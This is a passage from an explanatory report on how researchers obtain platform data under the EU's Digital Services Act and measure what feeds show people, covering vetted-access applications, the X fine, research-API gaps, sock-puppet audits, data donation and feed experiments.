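|---|---|---|
| Application through the EU's online portal | Researcher | None |
| Decision on the application | Coordinator in the platform's home country | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
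| Request to amend the data request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decision on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Call for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choice of a mediator | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Coordinator, platform and perhaps the researcher | 40 working days |
| Access to the data | Platform | A date that the coordinator sets |

If the platform used every stage and everyone took the full time, the process would last about 33 weeks, not counting any extension. But the coordinator can refuse mediation. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands, and the platform pays the costs either way.

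A researcher can apply to the coordinator in their own country or directly to the one where the platform has its EU base. The home coordinator gives only an opinion, and the platform's coordinator decides. For most very large platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland, which accepts documents only in English or Irish. It can refuse an application that fails any of seven tests:

- each researcher belongs to a research organisation
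- they are independent of commercial interests
- they have disclosed their funding
- they can keep the data secure and confidential
- the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate
- the project studies systemic risks in the EU or measures against them
- the results will be free for the public to read.

Data security probably takes the most preparation. Applicants have to identify the risks to the people whose data they will use and explain how they will reduce those risks. For personal data, this usually means a data protection impact assessment. The coordinator may require a secure processing environment, a system that researchers log in to but cannot export the data from. The system's operator must give each researcher a separate identity, limit them to the approved data, log their access and provide enough computing power for the project.

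The platform has only two grounds for asking the coordinator to change a request. It can argue that it doesn't have access to the data, for example because they are encrypted, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information. Commercial sensitivity doesn't automatically justify a refusal, though it can justify stricter conditions. Once researchers have access, the platform must explain the data to them. It can't add its own rules on deletion or ban standard analysis software unless the coordinator's request allows it.

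### How the first applications fared

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They and a colleague wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly amplified candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's tool did not deliver reliably, and for non-public data such as the content users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

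On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) explains that it failed five of the seven tests. The applicants had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames, shown that they met the security requirements, explained which results they would publish, or said enough about their independence from commercial interests. They also failed to prove that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's languages.

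Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They wrote the application like a research grant proposal, but the regulator was making a legal decision that could be challenged in court. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They had applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance, so later applicants should find the process easier. But the decision came about 15 months after the Romanian election, too late to help anyone respond to what happened in it.

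By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications. Most asked for data from social media platforms and concerned risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). A Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) that no researcher had obtained any data by then. Coordinators still had not approved any applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Anyone can check for the first approval on the portal, where coordinators must publish a summary of each request they send to a platform.

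Researchers struggle to request exactly the right data when they don't know what a platform holds. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that they may not know enough to be as specific as the law demands. The catalogues should solve this, but Weller called them superficial. Money is another obstacle. Funders often want proof of data access before they award a grant, but researchers without a grant can rarely afford the time and legal help needed to get it. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) calls this a vicious cycle.

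### What research tools leave out

Researchers who gain access to a platform's public data may receive only part of it. Bekavac (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested this with two sock-puppet accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. Bekavac saved every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed delivered to the accounts, then searched for those posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API.

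Meta's tool covered only accounts with enough followers, and this rule alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, 17.7% to 23.3% of the posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) adds that some of the missing posts had been viewed millions of times. The exact percentages come from only two accounts and might differ for other users, but the follower rule applies to everyone who uses Meta's tool.

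The tools also removed information from the posts that remained. TikTok sent 186 pieces of information about a post to an ordinary web browser but only 32 to researchers, while Instagram sent 236 and 100. The missing items included labels for AI-generated content and signs that the platform had demoted a post, so researchers could see how people reacted to a post but not how the platform had treated it. Live streams and Stories (posts that disappear after 24 hours) never reached researchers because the tools could take up to four days to add new material. Meta also limited researchers to 1,000 queries a week, which they could use up by collecting the comments on a few viral posts.

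Gaps in platform data can bias a study as well as shrink its sample. Suppose users see 1,000 posts about a vaccine, of which 200 make false claims, and the platform removes 150 of the false ones before a researcher searches for them. The search returns 850 posts, only 50 of which make false claims. The researcher would conclude that about 6% of the posts people saw made false claims, when the true figure was 20%.

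Platforms have a good reason to withhold some posts, since a person who deletes a video may not want it studied. This reason is much weaker when the platform itself removed the post after millions of people had seen it.

A research tool can return incomplete results even when it is working properly. In an earlier test, *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), the tool returned at most 65% of the videos requested, and the researchers collected 577,517 instead of more than a million. TikTok's documentation says that deleted and private videos reduce the number returned, and the researchers used the shortfall as a rough measure of how much content had disappeared. However, they could not explain a gap in the 2018 data and suspected an internal error.

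### Checking a tool before relying on it

A researcher can find many of these faults by comparing the tool with what users see.

| Possible fault | Check | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing posts | Save posts from a real feed, then search for each one | The author deleted the post or made it private |
| Posts that disappear later | Repeat the same search every week | The same |
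| Wrong counts | Compare the tool's number with the public page at the same moment | The tool updates late |
| Missing information | List what the web page sends to a browser and compare | The missing items have no research use |
| Unstated limits | Search for posts from small accounts as well as large ones | The instructions state the limit |

If a video's view counts differ, for example 1.2 million on its page and 900,000 in the tool, the researcher should compare them again a week later. If the gap has closed, it was probably caused by a delay; otherwise, the two counts may use different definitions. For example, the public count may include estimated co-viewers, as YouTube's now does, while the tool counts only plays.

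The check can be small. If a tool is missing about 5% of posts, a random sample of 200 will normally give an estimate between 2% and 8%. The researcher should draw the sample from posts that users saw, because a sample from the tool can't contain the posts it is missing. Under the delegated regulation, researchers can cite evidence that a source is unreliable as a reason to request the same data through the vetted route.

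### What platforms count as data

A platform can also limit access by defining "data" narrowly. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the term. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined platforms' responses to a public consultation and the catalogues they later published. Booking.com and Amazon argued that data should mean only raw numerical datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data at all. Meta said platforms should not have to create new data for researchers.

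Meta's point is reasonable if a project would require months of engineering. But accepting it could also prevent a study of something the platform has chosen not to record, such as how many similar videos in a row each teenager receives. Narrow definitions are a particular problem for qualitative researchers, because someone studying how a company decided what to demote may learn more from internal documents than from click data. In their catalogues, TikTok, Amazon and Temu mostly list numerical measures, while the fashion retailer Zalando offers the widest range, including experiments and documents about moderation.

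Article 40(12) does not define "publicly accessible" either. Meta has changed its own definition three times since it launched its research tool. Bekavac and Palmieri propose that the phrase cover everything a platform recommends to users and all the information it sends to their devices. That would prevent a platform from calling a post private after showing it to millions of strangers. It would also include posts by people with very few followers, who may not expect anyone to study them, so researchers would need to protect their identities.

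### The case against X

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found that X's blue checkmark misled users about who was behind an account, that its advertising repository was inadequate and that the company had obstructed researchers. The obstruction of researchers accounted for €40 million of the fine.

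The details became public when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026, describing it as secret censorship. The decision's section on researchers concerns only data that anyone could see on X. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that for five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It sometimes asked an applicant for more information on one point, then rejected the application because of another.

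The decision also interprets the law in ways that should help researchers studying other platforms. A platform can't charge for access to public data or reject someone for lacking a university post. Researchers don't have to be in the EU, and they can collect posts about elections outside the EU if the comparison helps them understand risks within it. A platform's terms also can't forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public data with their own software).

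X then had to propose a plan to correct the breaches. It promised free access to public data, faster decisions and terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. It also promised an advertising repository with better search, more information and an API. On 15 June 2026 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, found the changes only partly adequate. It considered the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient.

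The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 16 July. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission carefully considered the Board's opinion and clarified several points that X had to take into account. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. Rejecting the plan might have delayed improvements that researchers had wanted since 2023, but accepting it made the result depend heavily on an audit that the Board had considered inadequate.

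Bekavac and Palmieri give a reason to share the Board's concern. An auditor could check only that X has an application form, charges nothing for access and has rewritten its terms, and not whether the data are complete. X promised access to "appropriate volumes of data" but didn't say how much that was. It also changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of DSA audits. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that the auditor should compare the data X gives researchers with what users see, as Bekavac did for Instagram and TikTok. They also point out that X has promised only to remove the ban on scraping from its terms, so it could still block researchers' software.

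### Meta and TikTok

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also broken the rules on public data. It said their procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The Commission has not issued a decision on this point in either case.

The findings against Meta also covered how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Meta settled those matters with commitments that the European Commission accepted on 30 November 2026. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers, so the part of the case about their access to data apparently remains open. TikTok's commitments of December 2025 covered only its advertising repository, and its case on researchers' access is also unresolved.

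Bekavac's results are directly relevant to both cases. If the Commission treats Meta and TikTok as it treated X, it will concentrate on who gets access and how quickly. A decision that also set a standard for how complete the data must be would help more, because fast approval is of little use to someone studying posts that the tool leaves out.

### The UK's proposals

The UK's Online Safety Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government set up a system of data access for online safety research. In September 2026 the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, a publicly funded group co-chaired by the universities of Sheffield and Cambridge, published a report with its proposals. Its lead author, Boutopoulou, writes that no single route to access will meet every need.

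The taskforce wants regulators to clarify how researchers may lawfully scrape public data, and it wants Parliament to consider later whether to protect researchers who scrape in the public interest. It also proposes a standard process for people to donate their own platform records. The taskforce recommends an independent body, set up by law, to act as an intermediary between researchers and platforms for data that researchers can't get through scraping or donations.

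Such a body could solve some of the problems that the EU's first applicants had. It could maintain one secure system for everyone instead of expecting each university to design its own safeguards, and its staff would learn over time what data platforms hold. It would also take years to build, because its funding, powers and technical design are still undecided. Until then, UK researchers can apply under the DSA, which accepts applicants from outside the EU, but only for projects about risks within the EU.

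### Data for everyone or only for approved researchers

In *The Soap Box as a Black Box*, written before the DSA existed, Leerssen (2020) criticised the trend towards giving data only to trusted regulators and researchers. Leerssen argued that this limits how many people can investigate, who they are and how independent they can be, and proposed also making data public.

Experience since then supports much of this argument. The vetted route had produced no datasets almost a year after it opened. Journalists and campaigners outside research organisations can't use it, although they have uncovered many problems on platforms. Applicants for public data depend on the company they want to study, and X showed how a company can use that dependence. By contrast, anyone can search advertising repositories without having to justify their question. Open data also make studies easier to check. Goanta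 and Iamnitchi point out that when only one team may see a dataset, peer reviewers can't verify the team's results.

The strongest argument for vetting is privacy. A list of everything a person has watched could reveal an illness, a pregnancy or their politics, and might identify them even without a name. Facebook once let outside developers collect a lot of personal data, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used information about tens of millions of people for political campaigns. Even after being rejected themselves, Goanta and Iamnitchi say that as citizens they would be disappointed if researchers could get such sensitive data without strict safeguards.

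This argument applies to records about individuals. It is much weaker for posts that a platform has recommended to millions of people, and weaker still when the platform sells the same data to companies. Leerssen proposed public access as a supplement to the other routes, so the two positions are compatible. A platform could publish the reach of its most widely shown posts and let only vetted researchers study personal viewing histories.

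Public totals would still not show how unevenly a platform distributes a subject, as in the example where 4,000 people received all the weight-loss videos. A platform could publish part of that information safely by reporting how many users received no such videos in a day, how many received between one and ten, and how many received more than 50. Researchers would need the individual records to find out who was in the last group and what the feed had shown them beforehand.

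## Measuring what people are shown without the platform's help

Researchers who can't get a platform's records can gather their own evidence. Sock-puppet accounts, which simulate users, are best for finding out how a feed reacts to a certain kind of behaviour. Recordings that real users share of their feeds are best for finding out what people were shown. Experiments that change what volunteers see and measure the effect are best for finding out whether a feed changed people's opinions or habits.

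### Simulated users

A sock-puppet study uses accounts that differ only in the trait under study, such as political interests. Researchers train each account by making it watch, like or follow chosen material, then record what the platform recommends and compare the groups. For example, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) used about 200 accounts with different interests to measure how much news and politics each kind of account received, in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*.

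Two accounts with identical histories may get different videos, so a comparison between groups needs several accounts in each. Suppose three accounts trained on Republican videos receive 30%, 40% and 50% Republican material, while three trained on Democratic videos receive 25%, 35% and 45% Democratic material. The averages differ by 5 points, but accounts within each group differ by up to 20, so the gap could easily be chance. Adding more accounts could settle the question, but recording thousands more videos from the same six would not.

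### TikTok in the 2024 US election

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok treated supporters of the two main US parties alike. Each week from 30 April to 4 November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts, each on its own phone, for invented people aged 22 to 24. Software made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Nine accounts spent a day playing up to 400 videos from channels that supported the Democrats, and nine did the same with Republican channels. The other three skipped this step. For the next six days, every account played whatever TikTok's For You feed recommended.

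*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes some of the precautions. The accounts paused for an hour after every ten videos so that TikTok would not identify them as bots. The researchers compared Democratic and Republican accounts in pairs from the same state and week, and ignored any extra videos that one account in a pair had watched.

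*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that only 323 of its 567 attempts were usable. TikTok detected some of the bots, and the Texas phones lost their connection for weeks one summer. The team also had to replace two Republican training channels that disappeared partway through.

The successful accounts received about 284,000 recommendations. Three AI models read the transcripts and voted on whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material that matched their training than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Most of the second difference came from videos attacking the account's own party, which made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts received and 5.8% of those that Republican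 accounts received.

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether popularity could explain the Republican skew. If Republican videos were more popular, a neutral system that favoured popular videos would also produce a skew. The researchers built 48 models of such a system, using public figures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and the real skew was larger than these models predicted. They also calculated that a hidden measure of popularity could explain the gap only if it differed between the parties' videos 98 times as much as likes did. These results are not conclusive, because viewing time may matter more to TikTok than likes, and outsiders have no figures for it.

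The training material could also have caused part of the difference. The researchers matched channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok recommends similar creators to people who watch independent creators, the two groups would get different feeds even if the system took no account of party.

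Errors in classifying the videos are another risk, especially as only 26% of the recommendations had a transcript. Suppose each group of accounts received 100 videos that matched its training, but the AI models identified 90 of the Republican ones and 80 of the Democratic ones. Republican accounts would appear to receive 12.5% more matching videos. The researchers checked the models against human judgements and found that videos with transcripts had a similar party balance to a sample without them, which makes an error of this size less likely. An earlier sock-puppet study of YouTube by the same team found a left-leaning skew, so the team's methods do not always produce a skew in the same direction.

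The study gives good evidence that TikTok's feed treated these two sets of accounts differently, but it can't establish why. The researchers say the cause could be TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. The survey is weak support because it asked about a period that included Donald Trump's victory and return to office, when any feed would probably have contained more about him.

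### How simulated users differ from real ones

The TikTok accounts watched each training video for a minute and each recommended video for ten seconds, according to PsyPost. Real people linger on some videos and skip others, and TikTok learns from the difference. One person who dislikes a video attacking their party might swipe it away after a second and get fewer like it, while another might angrily watch it to the end and get more. A bot that watches every recommendation for ten seconds does neither, so it shows how TikTok reacts to the first day's training but not how a feed and a person shape each other over time.

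The accounts were also only a week old, and a feed may change a great deal over months of use, in either direction. Bodo and colleagues argue that without a comparison with real users, researchers can't know whether an effect found with sock puppets exists anywhere else.

One remedy is to give the bots real people's histories. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They wanted to know whether people watched partisan videos because YouTube recommended them or because they wanted to see them. Their method had three steps:

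1. Several bots watch the same series of videos that a real person watched, so that YouTube treats them all like that person.
2. One bot continues to copy the person's choices. The others start following a fixed rule, such as always playing the first recommendation.
3. The researchers compare how partisan the bots' later videos are.

The difference between the two kinds of bot is the effect of the person's own choices:

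effect of choice = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

Suppose the person's later videos score 0.6 on a scale from moderate (0) to highly partisan (1), and the rule-following bot's videos score 0.4. The person's own choices then account for the 0.2 difference, and following the recommendations would have led to more moderate videos.

On average, bots that followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules watched less partisan material than the real users whose histories they had copied. The gap was largest for people who watched the most partisan videos. After a burst of highly partisan videos, people went on to watch more of them than bots with the same history did. This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pulling these users towards the extremes.

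But the histories came from people who already used YouTube. If a recommendation two years earlier had introduced someone to a partisan channel that they now visit by habit, the formula would count those visits as the person's own choice. The method therefore measures what recommendations add from a certain point onwards, and may miss how earlier ones helped form the habit.

### Robin, a plug-in that recorded people's browsing

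In data donation, real users give researchers their own platform records, so the researchers don't have to simulate people. The simplest method is for users to download their activity file and pass it on, usually after software on their own computer has removed anything the study doesn't need. A single TikTok file can cover months of viewing history. But the file contains only what the platform chose to include, so some researchers ask volunteers to install software that records the feed itself.

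Bodo and colleagues built a browser plug-in of this kind, called Robin. They planned to recruit 1,600 people from an existing Dutch survey panel that represented the population by age, education and income, and to record their browsing for two years. When a participant opened a site on an approved list, the plug-in sent the traffic through the researchers' server, which decrypted it, saved a filtered copy and passed it on. The copy could include the news, search results, advertisements and prices a person was shown, as well as what they clicked and which trackers followed them.

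The approved list had more than 300 sites in ten categories, including 117 news sites, 39 web shops, 16 search engines and 6 social media sites. Banks and doctors' websites were not on it. For each site, a researcher had to write down why the project needed it and what private information the recording might pick up by accident. The list limited the intrusion, but Robin missed any site the team had not thought of, and adding one could mean asking all participants for consent again.

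As a second safeguard, filters removed passwords, bank details, private messages and information about people who had not agreed to take part. Each site needed its own filter, which could stop working without warning whenever the site changed its design. The panel company insisted on removing home and email addresses too. A steering committee with equal numbers of members from the university and the panel company, plus one outside member, could veto decisions that affected participants. The team planned to delete the raw data five years after its last publication.

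About half of the people asked in a trial agreed to take part, and slightly fewer did in the real recruitment. This matters because those who refuse may use the internet differently. Suppose 40% of the population worry a lot about privacy, and a quarter of them agree to take part, compared with two thirds of everyone else. Half the population would agree, but the worried would make up only 20% of participants. Robin's researchers could correct for this better than most, because the survey panel already held information about the people who refused.

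Robin worked only on computers, which the team considered its most important limitation in 2017. It recorded nothing on phones, tablets or smart televisions, where apps keep their data separate from one another. This would be a worse limitation for studying TikTok, which people mostly use on phones. People may also behave differently when they know someone is recording them. The researchers acknowledged that ethics required them to keep participants aware of the recording, although the research would have benefited if participants had forgotten about it.

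Platforms can also try to stop such projects. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, although the volunteers had chosen to install the extension.

### Newer recordings

The National Internet Observatory, which Northeastern University set up with money from the US National Science Foundation, is closer to a permanent panel. American volunteers install a browser extension or a phone app that records parts of what they see online, and outside researchers can apply to analyse the data on a secure system. The phone app fills Robin's largest gap, although phone operating systems still limit what it can record.

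Most recording projects are shorter and study one platform. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect posts from the personalised and chronological Twitter feeds of 806 people, then asked them about each post. They reported in 2025 that 62% of the political posts in the personalised feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. Hostility towards the other side appeared in 46% of political posts in the personalised feed and 38% in the chronological one. Participants did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had chosen for them.

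That last finding may help explain why the posts were there. The system predicted what people would respond to, and people can respond to posts they would rather not have seen. Asking people what they wanted revealed this, which even a larger difference between the feeds would not have done.

A Stanford-led study in August 2026 used an extension to record the For You and Following feeds of 715 US users of X, according to Bonk's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the finding as the algorithm mistaking outrage for interest. Democrats received more ragebait than Republicans, but the exact reason is unclear, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

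X could produce this result even if it applied the same formula to both parties. Suppose the formula counts every reply as a sign of interest, and Democrats reply angrily to 4% of the posts they dislike while Republicans reply to 2%. It would then show Democrats more posts they dislike. X could also have adjusted the formula, or conservatives might post more of the material that provokes replies. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using recordings of the feed alone.

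### Finding something rare

A few hundred people are enough to compare common kinds of post, but not to study something that few people see. If 1,000 people each see 200 items a day, they see 200,000 in total. An item that fills one impression in 10,000 will then appear about 20 times:

expected showings = people × items per person × share of impressions = 1,000 × 200 × 1/10,000 = 20

Twenty showings are enough for a rough estimate if they go to 20 different people, but personalised feeds tend to show the same kind of thing repeatedly to the same users. The table gives three ways the platform could distribute the same number of showings.

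| Share of all users who see it | Showings per affected user | Expected number of affected people in the panel | Chance that the panel misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 20 | Almost zero |
| 0.4% | 5 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1 | 37% |

In the last row, more than a third of such panels would include no affected people, and researchers might conclude that the item did not exist. About another third would include one, and the estimated total would be about right by luck. The rest would include two or more, and the estimate would be at least double the true figure.

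Recording for a month would not solve this. The panel would record about 600 showings instead of 20, but if the same people remained affected, all 600 might come from one person. The precision of the estimate depends on how many affected people are in the panel, and only a larger panel would include more of them. Estimating the size of this group to within 20% would require a panel of about 96,000 people.

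Researchers can recruit people who are more likely to be affected, such as teenagers who have had an eating disorder. This would show what the feed does to them, but not how common the problem is in the population. Researchers can also show that a rare kind of feed is possible by training sock puppet accounts to behave like the few people who might receive it. They would probably still need the platform's logs to count those people.

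### The 2020 experiments with Meta

Recordings do not show whether a feed changes its users, but researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different feeds and comparing the groups afterwards.

During the 2020 US election, academics ran experiments on users' feeds in cooperation with Meta. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved people to chronological feeds in an experiment that included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The feeds changed considerably, but the researchers detected no effect on people's political attitudes or on how polarised they were. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

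In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged how people had interpreted the first experiment. Around the election, Meta had introduced temporary measures to limit misinformation, and Bagchi's team estimated that views of untrustworthy news on Facebook had fallen by about a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared chronological feeds with a version of the algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

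Suppose untrustworthy news normally fills 4% of the personalised feed and 4.5% of the chronological feed, but the temporary measures reduce the personalised feed's share to 3%. During the experiment, the chronological feed would contain 50% more untrustworthy news than the personalised feed, compared with only 12.5% more in normal times. The comparison was still fair for the autumn of 2020, because Meta had assigned people at random and both groups used Facebook during the same months. But it could make Facebook's usual algorithm look better than it was. The dispute shows only that the experiment could not rule out that the usual algorithm changes political attitudes.

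### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X suggests another reason why the Meta study found no effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did not need the company's cooperation because X lets users choose between a personalised feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the personalised feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately study the effects of switching it on and off.

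Switching it on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched to the personalised one were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

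Across the questions about policy and current events, the average shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. That is small for one person but could matter across an electorate. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents. People did not change which party they supported or become more hostile to the other one.

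Switching the personalised feed off had no detectable effect on opinions. A small sample doesn't explain this result, since about 3,760 people took part in that comparison and only about 1,200 in the other comparison.

The researchers found a likely reason for the difference by using a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. The personalised feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to the personalised feed began to follow more conservative activists. Those activists' posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, so someone who later switched the algorithm off would keep seeing them.

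Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened on Facebook and Instagram. If so, turning off an algorithm after years of use would reveal little about what it had already done. The same problem would affect the YouTube bot experiments, which count people's existing habits as their own choices. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much control they like to have, which could explain part of the result.

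The experiment shows that the feed changed opinions and offers a plausible explanation of how, but it does not show why X promoted those posts. X may have promoted them because they attracted more responses. Posts in the personalised feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022, could have influenced the system, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought it. X can also change its algorithm during an experiment without telling anyone.

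### Changing one ingredient of the feed

Replacing a whole feed changes its order, authors and topics at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. They recruited 1,256 X users for a ten-day experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, a language model identified these posts, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others before the page appeared.

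The researchers asked people to rate how warmly they felt towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the ratings by more than 2 points, and seeing more lowered them by more than 2 points. Democrats and Republicans reacted in much the same way. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* adds that people who saw more hostile posts felt angrier and sadder, while those who saw fewer spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

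This experiment addresses a narrower question than the one by Gauthier and colleagues, but does so more precisely. It shows that hostile posts change how people feel about their opponents, even though switching the entire algorithm on or off did not. This may be because the extension changed the amount of hostility more than X's own settings do. The fall in time spent also suggests that a platform has a commercial reason to leave such posts where they are, though it doesn't show that X's staff chose to do so.

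The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so the results may not apply to people who use X mostly on their phones. The study also lasted only ten days. The two-point change could grow with longer exposure or disappear when people return to their usual feeds.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How does the feed react to a certain behaviour? | Sock-puppet accounts | Real users behave differently |
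| Did the user or the recommendations drive what they watched? | Counterfactual bots | Earlier recommendations may have shaped the user's habits |
| What did real people receive? | Data donation or recording software | Volunteers are unusual, and the software may not cover phones |
| How many people saw something rare? | A very large panel or the platform's logs | A few people may account for nearly all the showings |
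| Does the feed change opinions? | Random assignment to different feeds | The platform may change its algorithm during the study |
| Does one kind of post change opinions? | An extension that reorders the feed | The change may be larger than any the platform would make |
| Why did the platform choose an item? | A combination, to rule out some explanations | The real weights and motives remain hidden |

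None of these methods yet matches a television panel in size or duration. Nielsen follows more than 40,000 US homes throughout the year, while the largest of these X studies to capture people's feeds had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days. Television viewing is also easier to measure, because a meter only has to identify a broadcast that anyone can record. Software that records a feed has to save the items as well, since there may be no other copy outside the platform.

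Bodo and colleagues called for permanent national panels modelled on Nielsen's, with independent oversight. Robin showed that researchers could recruit from a representative sample and protect its members' privacy, but this took far more time and money than they expected. Television panels survive because broadcasters and advertisers need ratings to set prices. Platforms already sell advertising using their own figures, so a panel that recorded what people are shown would probably need public money.

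## Deciding how much platforms should disclose, and to whom

Volunteers' recordings can show what some people saw, but only a platform can count everyone who saw a rarely shown item, or say how much weight it gives to likes and replies. Platforms object that disclosing this information would expose users' private lives, give away trade secrets and help people manipulate the ranking. In the United States, they add that the government can't force them to speak. They also have a commercial reason to keep quiet, because advertisers, producers and rivals would bargain better if they knew more.

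### Would creators manipulate the ranking?

A recommender system often judges videos by cues, which are features that tend to go with quality but don't cause it. Suppose that 100 of 200 videos are good, and that a cue such as chapter headings appears on 80 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. A video with the cue is then good 80% of the time:

share that is good = good videos with the cue ÷ all videos with the cue = 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%

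Now the platform discloses that it favours chapter headings, and half of the other 80 bad videos add them, bringing the number of bad videos with headings to 60. The share of videos with headings that are good falls to 80 ÷ 140, or 57%. If half of the remaining good videos add headings too, the share rises only to 60%. Once every video has headings, they no longer help distinguish good videos from bad. The platform can stop using the cue, but it has still lost a useful way to find good videos.

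The damage from disclosing a cue depends on how much effort it takes to fake. If promotion is worth 50 units of effort to a creator, many creators will fake a cue that takes 5. A cue that takes 60 isn't worth faking, so it stays 80% accurate even if everyone knows about it. Adding chapter headings takes a few minutes, while making a video that thousands of people watch to the end is much harder.

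The risk of manipulation is a reason to withhold cues that are easy to fake, but not the whole ranking system. Similarly, the EU's platform-to-business regulation allows a platform to withhold details if disclosing them would, with reasonable certainty, let people harm consumers by manipulating search results, so a general worry about manipulation isn't enough.

Secrecy doesn't stop people from trying to game the algorithm, either. After X published some of its code in January 2026, users posted long threads of advice on how to go viral. One had more than 350,000 views, although a computer scientist told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released. X published more in August, and Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, advised musicians on uploading video directly, encouraging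 replies and avoiding penalties for links. Uploading a song to X instead of linking to it takes little effort and doesn't improve the song, but X may not mind, because uploads keep listeners on the app.

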